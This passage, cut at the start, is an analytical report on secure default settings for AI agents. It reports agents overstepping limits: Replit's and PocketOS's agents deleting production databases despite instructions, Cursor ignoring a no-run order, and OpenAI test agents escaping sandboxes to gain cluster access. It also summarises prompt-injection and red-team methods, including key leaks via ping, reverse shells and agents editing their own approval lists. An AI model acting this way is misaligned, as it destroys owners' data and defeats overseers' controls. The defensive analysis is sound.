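|---|---|---|---|
| Mage AI's Helm chart, before the fix | Yes | No | Nothing |
| kagent, May 2026 | No | No | Someone makes it public |
| AutoGen Studio, May 2026 | No | No | Someone makes it public |
| OpenClaw on an ordinary computer, 2026.2.20 | No | Yes | Someone makes it public, and an attacker gets the token or bypasses it |

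Mage AI's vendor both opened the address to outsiders and left out the password. The vendors of kagent and AutoGen Studio also left out the password, but the user opens the address, so a single mistake by the user is enough to give strangers control. Requiring a password by default would prevent this.

### Open platforms and unsigned triggers

Intruder, which sells a service for finding exposed systems, looked at a wider range of AI software. In a partner article published by The Hacker News, Intruder says it used public website certificate records to find just over 2 million hosts with 1 million exposed services. Many hosts were running as installed, with no authentication. Intruder checked the source code and found that many of the projects don't enable authentication by default.

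The company found more than 90 exposed instances of agent management platforms, including n8n and Flowise, in government, marketing, finance and other sectors. A visitor could change the agents' instructions or redirect their traffic. One Flowise installation listed its stored credentials but hid their values. An attacker could still use the tools connected to those credentials to extract data.

Intruder also sent the word "Hello" to more than 5,200 servers running Ollama, a program for hosting language models, and 31%, or about 1,600, replied. Strangers could use the models on those servers for free. Ollama isn't an agent, so a reply doesn't prove that a visitor could read files or run commands. One reply, however, described the model as an assistant connected to cloud management systems.

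Intruder then tested some of the applications in a lab. Several gave a new user a highly privileged account straight after installation, and others had fixed passwords in their example configuration files. These tests are better evidence about defaults than the scan, because a scan can't show whether a user removed a password. But Intruder doesn't say how many projects it tested or what share lacked authentication, so "many" can't be turned into a rate.

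Arrakis Security, which sells protection for AI agents, examined thousands of agents in customers' production systems over 12 weeks. Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* reports that 22.9% of them had at least one unsecured trigger. In some cases, anyone who knew the web address could start the agent. Other triggers accepted requests from addresses they should have rejected, or accepted the same request twice, which can be less serious.

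About 76% of the enabled agents hadn't run in the previous 60 days, and an outsider could start roughly a quarter of these through an unsigned webhook. At these rates, a company with 1,000 enabled agents would have about 190 dormant ones that an outsider could start. Some dormant agents might be quarterly jobs still in use. Dormant agents' stored credentials would still work, and people are less likely to notice unusual activity in an agent they have forgotten.

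The sample includes only Arrakis's customers, who may have bought the product because they already had a problem. The figures also don't distinguish triggers that shipped without a signature check from triggers whose check someone turned off, so they measure how common the weakness was among these agents but not how much of it came from templates.

### Four failures found by NVIDIA's red team

NVIDIA's red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, tested several agents over six months. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* lists four failures that recurred in the agents the team exploited: too little control over who could use the agent, tools that could run arbitrary code, no controls on outbound network traffic, and secrets stored in plain text. NVIDIA doesn't give the number of agents or say which settings were defaults. Its recommended remedies include its own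 sandbox, OpenShell.

Weak access control was the most common failure. Some agents held one employee's credentials and, though not open to the internet, accepted requests from anyone on the company's internal network. Any colleague could use them to act with that employee's permissions. Agents that ignored unauthorised users were much harder to attack.

The second failure often came from commands that developers need every day. Installing a package or running a project's tests can execute any code an attacker has placed in them, so a reviewer that allows these commands can allow almost anything. The testers could also sometimes avoid the command tool by having the agent write to a file that another program would later run, such as a shell's start-up file.

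Because the agents had no egress controls, the testers could make one open a reverse shell, a connection from the agent's machine to the attacker's that lets the attacker type commands directly. One agent wrote and ran the code for this after the testers presented the request as legitimate, and from then on they didn't need to persuade the model to carry out each step.

Where egress controls were strict, the testers had to work through the agent's chat. They had to keep the model cooperative, get past filters on its output and restart sessions when it began to refuse. NVIDIA reports that this slowed the testers and made their attacks less reliable.

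Egress controls didn't always keep secrets safe. The testers found access tokens in code repositories, command histories and environment variables. Developers often put secrets in environment variables to avoid storing them on disk, but any program in the agent's environment can usually read these settings, and an agent that can run commands can print them. When the network blocked a direct upload, the testers led the model towards the secrets in small steps until it included them in its chat replies. An attacker who can talk to an agent may therefore receive its data through the same connection, even if the agent can't contact any other address.

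## Whether users keep, tighten or loosen the defaults

If a vendor shipped an agent with a password, a narrow role, a sandbox and egress control, these defaults would protect only the users who kept them. Evidence from retirement saving, cloud accounts and databases suggests that people mostly keep defaults, but users of coding agents often don't, at least when the defaults repeatedly interrupt them.

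### Savings rates that employees didn't choose

Some of the best-measured evidence comes from outside computing. Madrian and Shea's *The Power of Suggestion* (working paper 2000, journal article 2001) studied a large US company that changed its 401(k), a workplace retirement plan, in April 1998. Until then, employees had to sign up. After the change, the company enrolled new staff automatically and put 3% of their pay into a low-risk fund. They could change the contribution rate or the fund, or leave the plan, at any time.

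Among employees with 3 to 15 months at the company, 86% of those hired under the new rule were saving, compared with 37% of those hired the year before. The company had also dropped a one-year waiting period, but Madrian and Shea found that earlier eligibility made almost no difference by itself.

Of the participants hired under automatic enrolment, 76% also stayed at the default rate of 3%, which only about 10% of participants in earlier groups had picked. Many of those who stayed at 3% would otherwise have saved nothing. Madrian and Shea calculated that if the default had only drawn in such people, about 53% of all new hires would have saved 3%. The actual share was about 65% (76% of the 86% who took part). So roughly one new hire in eight seems to have stayed at 3% when a similar colleague a year earlier would have picked another rate, usually a higher one.

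Madrian and Shea give two reasons for this. People put off making a change, and many took the default as advice from the company. The second reason could also apply to launch templates, since a new user may assume that the vendor recommends the settings it ships.

Defaults can last for years. *For Better or for Worse* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2001) found that half of the people automatically enrolled in retirement savings plans still had both the default contribution rate and the default fund after three years. But more people leave a default that is costly to them. *Automatic enrollment with a 12 percent default contribution rate* (Beshears, Guo and colleagues) examined a British firm that set the default at 12% of pay and added its own money only to contributions above that level, which made 12% a poor choice for most employees. After a year, 25% were still contributing at the default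 rate, compared with about half in plans with lower defaults.

The same employees were much more likely to keep the default investment, which they hardly noticed, than the default contribution rate, which took an eighth of their pay. For the whole year, 66% of them kept the default investment. Beshears and colleagues suggest that people had some idea of how much they wanted to save but little idea of how to choose between funds, or that the default fund already suited many of them. They studied one firm and had no comparison group, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere.

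### Cloud accounts that kept their security defaults

In October 2019, Microsoft began turning on "security defaults" for new customers of its cloud login service. These settings require multi-factor authentication, in which users prove their identity with something in addition to a password. Few people had adopted multi-factor authentication voluntarily. Miller (2025), an analyst who covers Microsoft, writes that less than 2% of monthly active users had it when the company first offered it to all Office 365 and Microsoft 365 customers.

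Weinert (2022), then Microsoft's director of identity security, reported in *Raising the Baseline Security for all Organizations in the World* that more than 30 million organisations had Microsoft's security defaults by May 2022. He wrote that most organisations left the package on and that they suffered 80% less compromise than Microsoft's customers overall. He doesn't give the share that left it on. The 80% isn't a controlled comparison, because organisations with the package were mostly newer customers and may have differed in other ways.

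Microsoft then extended the package to older customers that had never changed a security setting, and expected this to protect another 60 million accounts. That figure is also evidence of inertia, since all those accounts belonged to organisations that had kept a weaker default.

Two things may explain why multi-factor authentication stays on even though it takes users some effort. Microsoft asks most users for a second proof of identity only when something such as their location or device calls for it, and employees who find this annoying usually can't turn it off because that takes an administrator. By contrast, a developer running a coding agent on a laptop often sees every prompt and also controls the setting that removes them.

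Storage offers weaker evidence. AWS now blocks public access by default to every new bucket in S3, its storage service. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* reports that such blocks covered 79% of buckets, up from 73% a year earlier, and attributes the rise to both the April 2023 default and wider awareness of the problem. However, Tafani-Dereeper notes in *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study* that adoption was levelling off. This may be because the new default doesn't apply to older buckets. Some of the unblocked buckets may also be public on purpose, for example because they hold a website's images.

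### MongoDB's change to local-only listening

The database program MongoDB is a closer precedent for an agent's gateway. Its early versions accepted connections from any network and required no password. A user reported the problem in February 2012, and the developers took a little over two years to change the setting, according to *It's the Data, Stupid* from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines. Shodan found about 30,000 open MongoDB databases in 2015.

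The new default also arrived in stages. From version 2.6 to 3.4, only MongoDB's official packages for common Linux systems listened locally by default. Version 3.6 extended this to all MongoDB programs. By December 2015, the count of exposed databases had reached 35,000. One possible explanation is that people upgraded the program but kept an old configuration file with the unsafe setting (Loeb, 2015).

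A decade later, *MongoDB Ransom Isn't Back* (Morag, 2026) counted about 3,100 servers that anyone could use, less than a tenth of the 2015 figure. On 1,416 of them, a ransom note had already replaced the data. The safer default probably accounts for some of the drop, but the two searches may have used different criteria, and years of ransom attacks had given owners another reason to close their databases.

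Morag also found more than 200,000 MongoDB servers visible on the internet. Their owners, or whoever wrote their configuration, had evidently changed the default of accepting only local connections, perhaps because their applications ran on other machines. But only about 1.5% of those servers were fully open, so the default may have helped even where people changed it. They had to expose the server deliberately, and MongoDB's documentation warns users to secure the database before doing so.

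Other people's templates can remove that step. Over three months, Morag found 763 container images on Docker Hub, a public library of such images, with a command that made MongoDB listen on all interfaces without a password. Most had only a few hundred downloads, but two projects had more than 15,000 each. A database started from one of these images isn't public until someone publishes its port. But a user who does that and changes nothing else has kept a default, the image author's rather than MongoDB's.

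### What public settings files show about coding agents

Claude Code originally asked for approval before most commands. When a user has allowed similar commands several times, it offers to save a rule so it won't ask again. UpGuard (2026), a company that sells security monitoring, collected 18,470 files of these rules from public projects on GitHub.

In 22.2% of the files, a rule allowed the agent to run `rm`, the command that deletes files, on any target without asking. Almost 20% allowed it to push code to a shared repository, and 14.5% allowed it to run any Python program, which can do nearly anything the user can. The most common risky rule, in 29% of files, allowed `find`, a search tool with an option that runs other commands, so some of these users probably allowed more than they intended.

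Very few users had tightened the defaults. Only 1.1% of the files contained a rule that forbade an action, though users can also put such rules in settings files outside the sample.

UpGuard's press release presents the deletion figure as "1 in 5 developers", which goes beyond the data because one developer can have several files. Developers normally keep these files out of public projects, so those who publish them may be less careful than average, or may be working on hobby projects where mistakes do little harm. A person who never saved a rule would usually have no file to publish, so the sample largely leaves out people who kept the default. The study is good evidence of what people allow once they start loosening the defaults, but it can't show what share of all users loosen them.

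### Automatic approval grows with experience

In a February 2026 study of Anthropic's usage data, new users let Claude Code work without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy*, a set of notes on the same study, puts the share above 40% for users with at least 750 sessions.

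The default at the time required approval, so even the new users in that 20% had changed a setting. Anthropic takes the view that trust builds gradually and that some people are adjusting the product to their taste (*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, reprinted by the Greek Courier, 2026). People who dislike approval prompts may also be more likely to keep using the agent for 750 sessions, in which case individual users changed less than the averages suggest.

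Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Some of them seem to have stopped approving actions in advance and instead watch the agent and step in when something goes wrong. This works when the agent takes the wrong approach to a bug, but it's too late once the agent has deleted a folder.

By June 2026, users had loosened the defaults further. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 25% of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips nearly all permission checks. About half of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands, and that share was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks. It also reports that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed programs, such as Python, that can run anything, but it doesn't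 make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with a rule.

The company's highest figure, 62% of users, is less informative because it combines those who had used the mode without checks with those who had clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, even once, for a harmless test. Three-quarters of sessions started with some form of check, so the default still had some influence.

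### How prompts teach people to accept

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering too many requests that rarely matter. Wang and colleagues give the example of a developer who asks Claude Code to reorganise a program's login module and receives dozens of approval prompts. They compare this to web browsers, where users clicked through more than 90% of some security warnings.

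Reading every prompt can seem a waste of time, as an invented example shows. Suppose a developer gets 60 prompts a day, reading each one carefully takes 15 seconds, and one in 2,000 would do harm. Reading them all takes 15 minutes a day, and a harmful command appears about once every 33 working days, so the developer spends more than eight hours reading for each one caught. That is worthwhile if the command would have wiped a production database, but not if it would have lost an hour's work. The developer doesn't know these odds, though, and learns from experience that pressing "yes" at once almost always gives the same result as reading.

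A user in this position can keep accepting prompts without reading them, or can stop the prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and the company's August 2026 announcement puts the figure at 97%. A careful user would also accept nearly everything if nearly everything were safe, so these rates don't prove carelessness. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them before starting work, so they don't approve everything they see. Some of those rejections were probably about design rather than safety, but a plan comes up less often than a command and gives the user something to judge.

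Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is more direct evidence. Partway through a coding session, a research vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only 13.6% refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with fatigue.

Fatigue can't be the whole explanation, since more than four in five testers missed the command even when they had seen few prompts. None of their own files were at risk in the test environment, so people might do better on their own projects. Some testers also may not have understood the command. Anthropic had a reason to publish a low catch rate for testers, because it was arguing for auto mode, whose classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

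Turning prompts off spares users annoyance and also lets them leave the agent to work alone. Willison describes Claude Code without prompts as a completely different product, because he can do something else while it solves a problem. With prompts on, even a user who doesn't mind them has to stay at the keyboard to answer them. In the same talk, Willison warns people never to use this mode, so it can appeal even to users who know the risk.

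Auto mode lets users avoid the prompts without dropping every check, so it may last longer as a default. Because Anthropic announced the change before it took effect, its figures can't include how many people have kept it. Some of the rules users saved earlier to loosen the defaults may also still apply. In auto mode, Claude Code ignores saved rules that would let the agent run arbitrary programs, such as a rule allowing all Python commands. Anthropic doesn't list deletion rules among those ignored, so a saved rule that allows every `rm` command may still bypass the classifier.

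### Which defaults are likely to last

In these cases, people mostly kept settings they had no reason to notice and changed the ones that got in their way. The predictions below apply this pattern to agents. Only the one about approval prompts is based on data from agent users, and the others are inferences from the savings, cloud and database cases.

| Default | Cost in ordinary work | Likely outcome |
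|---|---|---|
| Password or token created at set-up | One step at the start | Most users keep it |
| Gateway that accepts only local connections | None on one computer; no access from a phone or another machine | Lasts until the user wants remote access |
| Execution role limited to named resources | None until the agent needs a new resource | Lasts if the agent's work is stable |
| Sandbox without internet access | Little for editing files; a lot for installing packages or browsing | Depends on the task |
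| Approval for every command | Constant interruptions | Users accept by reflex or turn it off |
| Execution role with wildcard permissions | None | Most users keep it |

The two rows on execution roles show that users leave bad defaults in place as well as good ones. As Saltzer and Schroeder argued, people notice a missing permission but not an excessive one. Without regular review, permissions will tend to grow under any default, but an agent that starts with a narrow role gains only the permissions that somebody needed.

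Whether users keep a default can also depend on what they want the agent to do. OpenClaw's sandbox on Lightsail doesn't hinder someone who only wants to chat, but it does hinder someone who wants the agent to browse. A user who needs only internet access may run all three of AWS's commands for loosening the sandbox because they are the ready-made solution, and so lose the prompts too.

How far people loosen a setting depends partly on the next option they see. Claude Code, for example, offers to save a rule that allows commands. UpGuard explains that the rule has to cover similar commands, so the agent may suggest allowing `curl`, which transfers data over the internet, for any address when the user has approved only a few. A user who accepts replaces the original default with a second one that the vendor also chose.

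## How far defaults explain the recorded incidents

Many users loosen the settings they receive, so an accident with an agent isn't necessarily the fault of the vendor's default. The user may have removed a control that would have prevented the accident, or a control may have been on and failed. Classifying the known incidents requires knowing which setting allowed the harm, who chose it, and whether a stricter default would have stopped the agent, but public accounts rarely include all of this information.

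### Replit's agent and the live database

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live production database during a development task. Its user, the software investor Jason Lemkin, had told it to make no further changes. Wang and colleagues trace the deletion to a sandbox configuration that gave the agent write access to production resources.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said publicly that the deletion should never have been possible and that Replit would automatically separate development and production databases, which evidently hadn't been the default. Lemkin's instruction was only text for the model to follow, and no software enforced it. If the agent had only had a login for the development database, it couldn't have deleted the live data, however the model interpreted its instructions.

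Replit's remedy suggests that the boundary was missing from the start, rather than gradually weakened by the user's approvals. A vendor's default explains this loss better than it explains the others discussed here.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles, lost its production database on 24 April 2026. Its founder, Jer Crane, described what happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, which he posted after trying for more than a day to recover the data.

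PocketOS was using the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes, when it ran into a login that didn't match. It set out to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosts PocketOS's systems. It searched for an API token, which works as a password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Then it used the `curl` command to send Railway a single request to delete the volume, which held the live database. Crane says this took nine seconds.

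On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. The newest backup PocketOS could restore was three months old, so Crane spent the day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data, as Crane confirmed, according to Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing*.

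The "confession" in that headline is the model's answer when Crane asked why it had deleted the volume. It is weak evidence about the cause, because a model produces such an explanation afterwards and may not describe how it arrived at the action. The answer quotes one of the rules in force, which prohibited destructive commands in git, the version-control program, unless the user asked for them. The deletion was a request to Railway, not a git command, so the rule didn't literally cover it, and nothing outside the model would have enforced the rule anyway.

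### A token for web addresses that could delete storage

Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses of PocketOS's services. He says Railway's set-up process didn't warn him that the token could also delete storage. He also says Railway's tokens can't be limited by operation, environment or resource.

Railway disputes part of this. Writing for the company in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says customers could choose between several levels of access. An account token works throughout the customer's account, a workspace token in one workspace, and a project token in one project or even one environment. Outside applications can also request specific permissions from the user through OAuth. PocketOS's token had account-wide access, the broadest level. Abdelwahab concedes that the process didn't make the right choice obvious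 and that "the path of least resistance" led to a token with more access than the work needed.

Crane created the token, but Railway designed the process that steered him towards the broadest scope. It is therefore unclear whether that scope counts as a default or as his decision.

The narrower tokens Abdelwahab lists might not have helped. If Crane had limited his token to staging, Railway should have refused to delete a production volume. But he needed the token for web addresses, which probably belonged to the live service, in which case the narrowest suitable project token would have been one for the production environment. Abdelwahab mentions no way to restrict such a token to domain changes, so it could apparently still have deleted the live database. Of the limits Crane asked for, the limit by operation would have mattered most, and Railway's reply doesn't show that ordinary tokens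 had it.

PocketOS had the separation between testing and production that Replit's product lacked, but the separation didn't help because the token worked in both. An agent's real permissions include those of every usable credential it can find, so a review of the agent's own settings would have missed the token.

### Deletion without an undo

By default, Railway also gave customers 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made in the web dashboard, but a deletion through the API took effect immediately. Railway has since extended the 48-hour period to the API, and its *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May, gives an agent's deletion of a production database as the reason. With the new default, PocketOS could have reversed the deletion without waiting for Railway to find a copy, although the agent's request wouldn't have been blocked.

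Railway kept backups in the same volume as the data, as its documentation disclosed, so Crane believed the deletion had erased them. Abdelwahab says it only made them look unavailable, and that Railway keeps separate disaster copies at another site. Railway now delays the deletion of backups too. Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* reports that Crane also faced criticism. PocketOS could have reduced the damage by keeping a recent copy of its data with another provider.

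Crane also wants a confirmation step that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a text message to the owner. If the API had asked only for the volume's name, the agent could have looked it up and sent it.

Abdelwahab recommends that agents use Railway's MCP server, which issues short-lived tokens for the projects a user selects and offers a fixed set of tools. He claims that this makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue, but if the agent can also run shell commands and an old account token is still on the disk, it can send the same request that deleted PocketOS's database.

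### Cursor's unknown approval mode

Crane blames Cursor as well as Railway, but he doesn't say which approval mode was on. A user's bug report from about a week earlier, *Allow list disappears unless you choose sandbox*, lists three modes in version 3.1.14. Cursor could ask for approval every time, run everything, or run commands in a sandbox and fall back on a list of approved commands if that failed.

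If Cursor was set to ask before every command, somebody must have approved the deletion. The command contained the word `volumeDelete`, but people often miss such details, as most testers did in Anthropic's experiment with a dangerous command. If Cursor was set to run every command without asking, the user had removed the control. In sandbox mode, the outcome would have depended on whether the sandbox let `curl` contact Railway and, if not, whether `curl` was on the approved list. A team that deploys its software to Railway might have allowed both.

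It is unclear what Cursor's default was. Wang and colleagues report that Cursor asked before running shell commands. But in *Agent executes destructive git commands without confirmation*, a forum thread from February 2026 about version 2.5.17, someone who appears to work for Cursor replied that sandbox mode replaces approval of individual commands with limits on files and network access, and that Cursor's interface doesn't explain this well. An undated complaint, *Cursor default "Auto-Run Mode" "Command Allowlist" is recklessly dangerous*, describes that mode as the default. If the complaint is right, Cursor could have run new users' shell commands without approval while showing a list of approved commands that suggested otherwise.

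By late June, Cursor had an "Auto-review" mode. According to a copy of its documentation published by Tech Dev Notes (2026), calls on the approved list run immediately, other shell commands run in the sandbox when possible, and a classifier reviews the rest. Auto-review would have stopped the PocketOS request only if the sandbox had blocked Railway's address or the classifier had flagged the request as dangerous.

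In two other reports about Cursor, a control existed but did not cover the action that caused the damage. In the forum thread *Critical incident*, a user reported that the agent had left the project and deleted the local Documents folder. Someone who was again apparently on the staff replied that Cursor's "External-File Protection" applied to its editing tools but not to terminal commands. They added that macOS had a sandbox but Windows had no equivalent, so a permitted command on Windows could delete anything the user could. The vendor was responsible for that gap, though it is unclear whether the user had also turned on automatic running.

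Crane recounts the other case, from December 2025. Cursor's Plan Mode is meant to keep the agent from changing anything until the user approves a plan. A user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", but the agent deleted files and terminated programs that were running. A Cursor team member acknowledged a critical bug in the mode. The strict setting was already on, so a stricter default in the same faulty code wouldn't have helped. Preventing the deletions would have required a separate control, such as operating-system limits that made the project read-only.

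### The same fault in professional test environments

In 2026, models from Anthropic, Meta and Google reached real companies during tests because the people running the tests had misconfigured the evaluation environments. These environments didn't come from a commercial template, and the people responsible left routes open despite knowing far more about agents than a typical new user. Blocking every outside address by default would make most such mistakes harmless, because a forgotten setting would leave the model without a connection.

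OpenAI's test runs show how one exception can defeat a closed default. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA, several universities and elsewhere, examines how OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had put the agents in separate sandboxes with restricted network access and had disabled some of the models' own safeguards. The exception was a shared service that the agents could use to get the software packages they needed.

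The package service could contact the internet, and the agents found a way to make it send requests they chose. They could also write to its shared storage, which let agents in supposedly isolated runs exchange messages. In the process, they gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, with no outside attacker directing them. Blocking direct connections was the right default, but it offered little protection while the package service had much wider network access than its job required.

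### Testing the claim about open defaults

Wang and colleagues claim that open defaults are the source of every public incident in their corpus, but this is hard to test because they don't list the incidents. The corpus consists of 59 academic papers, 21 widely used agent products and 26 security plugins. They consulted public incident reports for details about the products, but they don't describe a search for incidents or a rule for deciding which to include. The only incident they name is Replit's deletion, for which they cite a page on Replit's blog. They also write that Aider, the coding tool without a sandbox, has associated incidents, but they don't describe any.

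Even a complete list of accidents wouldn't show that open defaults cause more of them. If 900 of 1,000 users have an open default, 100 have a closed one, and 2% of each group has an accident, then 18 of the 20 accidents happen under open defaults even though the default made no difference. To measure the default's effect, researchers would need to know how many people use each setting and how much risky work they do with it.

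The classification also favours the conclusion because it counts modes that users have to select, such as Cursor's Auto-Run, as open defaults. If a user turned off every prompt and then lost a database, the loss would count as evidence against the vendor's default.

Replit's deletion fits the claim. The PocketOS deletion is a useful check because it happened in late April 2026, probably too late to influence the survey. It doesn't fit if "default" refers to the agent product, since Wang and colleagues classify Cursor as partial. It fits better if "default" also covers Railway's token process and instant deletion. Both agents had more access than their tasks required, but that broader explanation no longer identifies the vendor's default as the cause.

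### Eleven attacks that researchers demonstrated

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* also analyses eleven attacks on real agent products. All eleven come from researchers' disclosures, and the paper reports no victims, though it calls the attacks "real-world". The security researcher Johann Rehberger published ten of them on his site, Embrace the Red, which is also one of the paper's listed affiliations. The security company Zenity published the other.

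The August 2025 attack on Claude Code shows how a small permission can be enough to leak secret keys. The attacker hides instructions in a code file, and the agent follows them. It reads secret keys from a settings file, then runs `ping`, a command that checks whether another computer responds, on a web address that contains the keys. To find that address, the computer queries the internet's naming system, and the query carries the keys to a server the attacker controls. Claude Code asked for approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown addresses, but it ran `ping` without asking.

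The table sorts the attacks by what made them possible. The last column is a judgement based on the paper's descriptions, and some cases could go in more than one category. Anthropic's approval of `ping`, for example, was both a mistake and a default.

| Attack | What the attacker achieved | What made it possible |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | A message made Copilot find private data and hide it in a link | Shipped: Copilot searched without asking the user |
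| Devin, exposed ports | A web page made the agent publish its entire file system | Shipped: the tool could expose any port |
| Devin, secrets | A web page made the agent send out stored secrets | Shipped: readable secrets and no egress control |
| ChatGPT memory | A document planted lasting instructions that sent out later chats | Shipped: outside text could change the memory |
| ChatGPT Operator | The agent copied personal data from a logged-in site to the attacker's page | Shipped: free movement between the two sites |
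| Amp | The agent added commands to its own approved list | Shipped: the agent could edit its settings |
| Claude Code | The agent leaked keys through `ping` | Shipped: `ping` needed no approval |
| AI ClickFix | A web page got the agent to paste a hidden command into a terminal | Shipped: no barrier between browser and terminal |
| Cursor | A ticket in the project tracker Jira made the agent leak passwords | User's change: approval off for Jira, or Auto-Run on |
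| DeepSeek | An uploaded file ran a script that stole the user's login token | Software flaw |
| Terminal DiLLMa | Control codes in a model's output took over the terminal | Software flaw |

On this count, the vendor's shipped settings or design allowed eight of the eleven attacks, and only one needed a user to loosen something first. That supports the case for stricter defaults, but it isn't an estimate of how often defaults cause harm, because researchers looking for flaws to report have good reason to test a product as delivered. A vendor can dismiss an attack that works only after the user has disabled the protections.

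Several of the eight have fairly simple remedies. Amp could have prevented its agent from editing the settings file, as Codex does with its own. The paper suggests limiting Devin's tool to a safe range of ports that can be changed only from outside the sandbox, but warns that the right range may depend on the task. A stricter default can therefore close the obvious gaps but can't give every task ideal permissions.

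All eleven demonstrations involve hostile content, but nobody has reported an attacker in the Replit or PocketOS deletions. Prompt injection may still cause at least as much harm as model errors, because stolen keys may leave no visible sign, while an owner notices a missing database within minutes.

The evidence about automatically created cloud roles also comes from demonstrations. Unit 42, Torkura and XM Cyber showed what an attacker could do with such roles, but none of the losses described here has been traced to one. Thefts of this kind could go unnoticed, since by default AWS's audit log doesn't record access to an agent's memory. The closest case with real attackers is Mage AI, but the powerful account there controlled a Kubernetes cluster, and Microsoft's report doesn't say what the attackers took or damaged.

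The table below covers only events outside researchers' demonstrations. PocketOS has three rows because three separate settings contributed to the loss.

| Incident | Enabling setting | Origin of the setting | Control that would have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Write access to production during development | Vendor's default | A login for the development database only |
| PocketOS, April 2026: credential | Account-wide token in a local file | User created it; Railway's process favoured broad access | A token limited to domain changes |
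| PocketOS: hosting service | Immediate deletion through the API | Railway's default, since changed | A 48-hour undo period, which would have limited the loss but not blocked the request |
| PocketOS: coding tool | Approval mode unknown | Unknown | A sandbox that blocked Railway's address, or a prompt that someone read |
| Cursor, Documents folder, undated | File protection that didn't cover terminal commands | Vendor's design; the user's approval mode is unclear | A sandbox limited to the project |
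| Cursor, Plan Mode, December 2025 | None; the restrictive mode was on | Software bug | Read-only access enforced by the operating system |
| Tests of Anthropic, Meta and Google models, 2026 | Test environments that could reach real companies | Misconfiguration by the people running the tests | Outside addresses blocked unless someone allows them |
| OpenAI test runs, 2026 | Package service with internet access and shared storage | OpenAI's own test environment | A service that only delivers approved packages and has no shared writable storage |

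## What a secure default configuration contains

Most of the controls that would have prevented these losses are ordinary, such as a login with fewer permissions or a blocked address, and a template's author could turn them on before the first launch. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) asks all software makers to build in protection this way. Its Secure by Design guidance, updated with partner agencies from other countries in October 2023, defines a product as secure by default if it resists the most common attacks as delivered, at no extra charge and without the user having to do anything more. CISA compares this protection to the seatbelts in every new car.

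### Guides to loosening instead of hardening

A vendor that ships unsafe settings often publishes a hardening guide, which tells customers how to make the product safe. CISA gives several reasons why these guides fail. Customers may never find them, and those who do may need programming skills or knowledge of attackers' methods to follow them. Some people who write the guides don't know those methods well, so even a customer who follows every step may remain exposed. A hardening guide also shows attackers which features are weak. AWS's advice to replace the AgentCore toolkit's automatic role before production is an example of such guidance.

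CISA proposes a loosening guide instead, which explains in plain language which protections a customer might remove and what each removal risks. The product starts out safe, so a customer who never opens the guide is still protected. An entry for a coding agent might read: "To install Python packages, let the agent download from PyPI. A malicious package could then run code in the sandbox." AWS's three commands for OpenClaw on Lightsail partly follow this approach, since they start from a working sandbox and come with a warning, but they remove several protections at once.

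CISA also wants products to keep reminding administrators about a protection they have turned off, as a car sounds an alarm for an unfastened seatbelt. For agents, a permanent warning in the dashboard is probably better than a repeated message, which users would soon dismiss without reading. CISA would rather have no setting where one secure value suits everyone, since users have to understand every setting they are given.

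According to the law firm ZwillGen, the October 2023 update extended these principles to developers of AI models, but the company that trains a model often isn't the one that packages the agent. The Australian Signals Directorate, CISA and other agencies gave more specific advice in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published in May 2026. It contains dozens of recommendations, but its "Secure by default" section covers only what an agent should do when it is uncertain or when something fails, so whoever writes a template still has to work out which settings to ship.

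### Ten settings to ship

The table combines recommendations from CISA, ASD, NVIDIA and OpenAI with the gaps that researchers found in real products.

| Shipped setting | What it stops | What it leaves possible | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| One identity per agent, with named resources | An attacker moving from one agent to the others' data | Misuse of the agent's own resources | Each new resource needs a new permission |
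| Read-only tools | Changes and deletions | Leaks of whatever the agent can read | A person has to make the changes |
| Sandbox | Commands that touch the rest of the computer | Damage to files inside the sandbox | Some programs need extra set-up |
| Default-deny egress | Uploads to a stranger's server | Leaks through permitted addresses or chat replies | Each new site needs an entry |
| Authentication and local-only listening | Strangers instructing the agent directly | Prompt injection through content the agent reads | A login, and extra work for remote access |
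| Secrets outside the agent's reach | Theft of passwords and keys | Harmful requests made while the agent has access | Another service to run |
| Approval for irreversible or outward actions | Sending, paying or deleting without anyone knowing | Harm that the reviewer overlooks | Waiting for a person |
| Logs the agent can't alter | An agent or attacker hiding what happened | The harmful action itself | Storage, and private data in the logs |
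| Spending, time and expiry limits | Endless loops and forgotten agents | Harm done within the limits | Long jobs may stop halfway |
| Refusal when a check fails | An agent running without its protections | Faults that no check covers | The agent is unavailable until someone fixes the fault |

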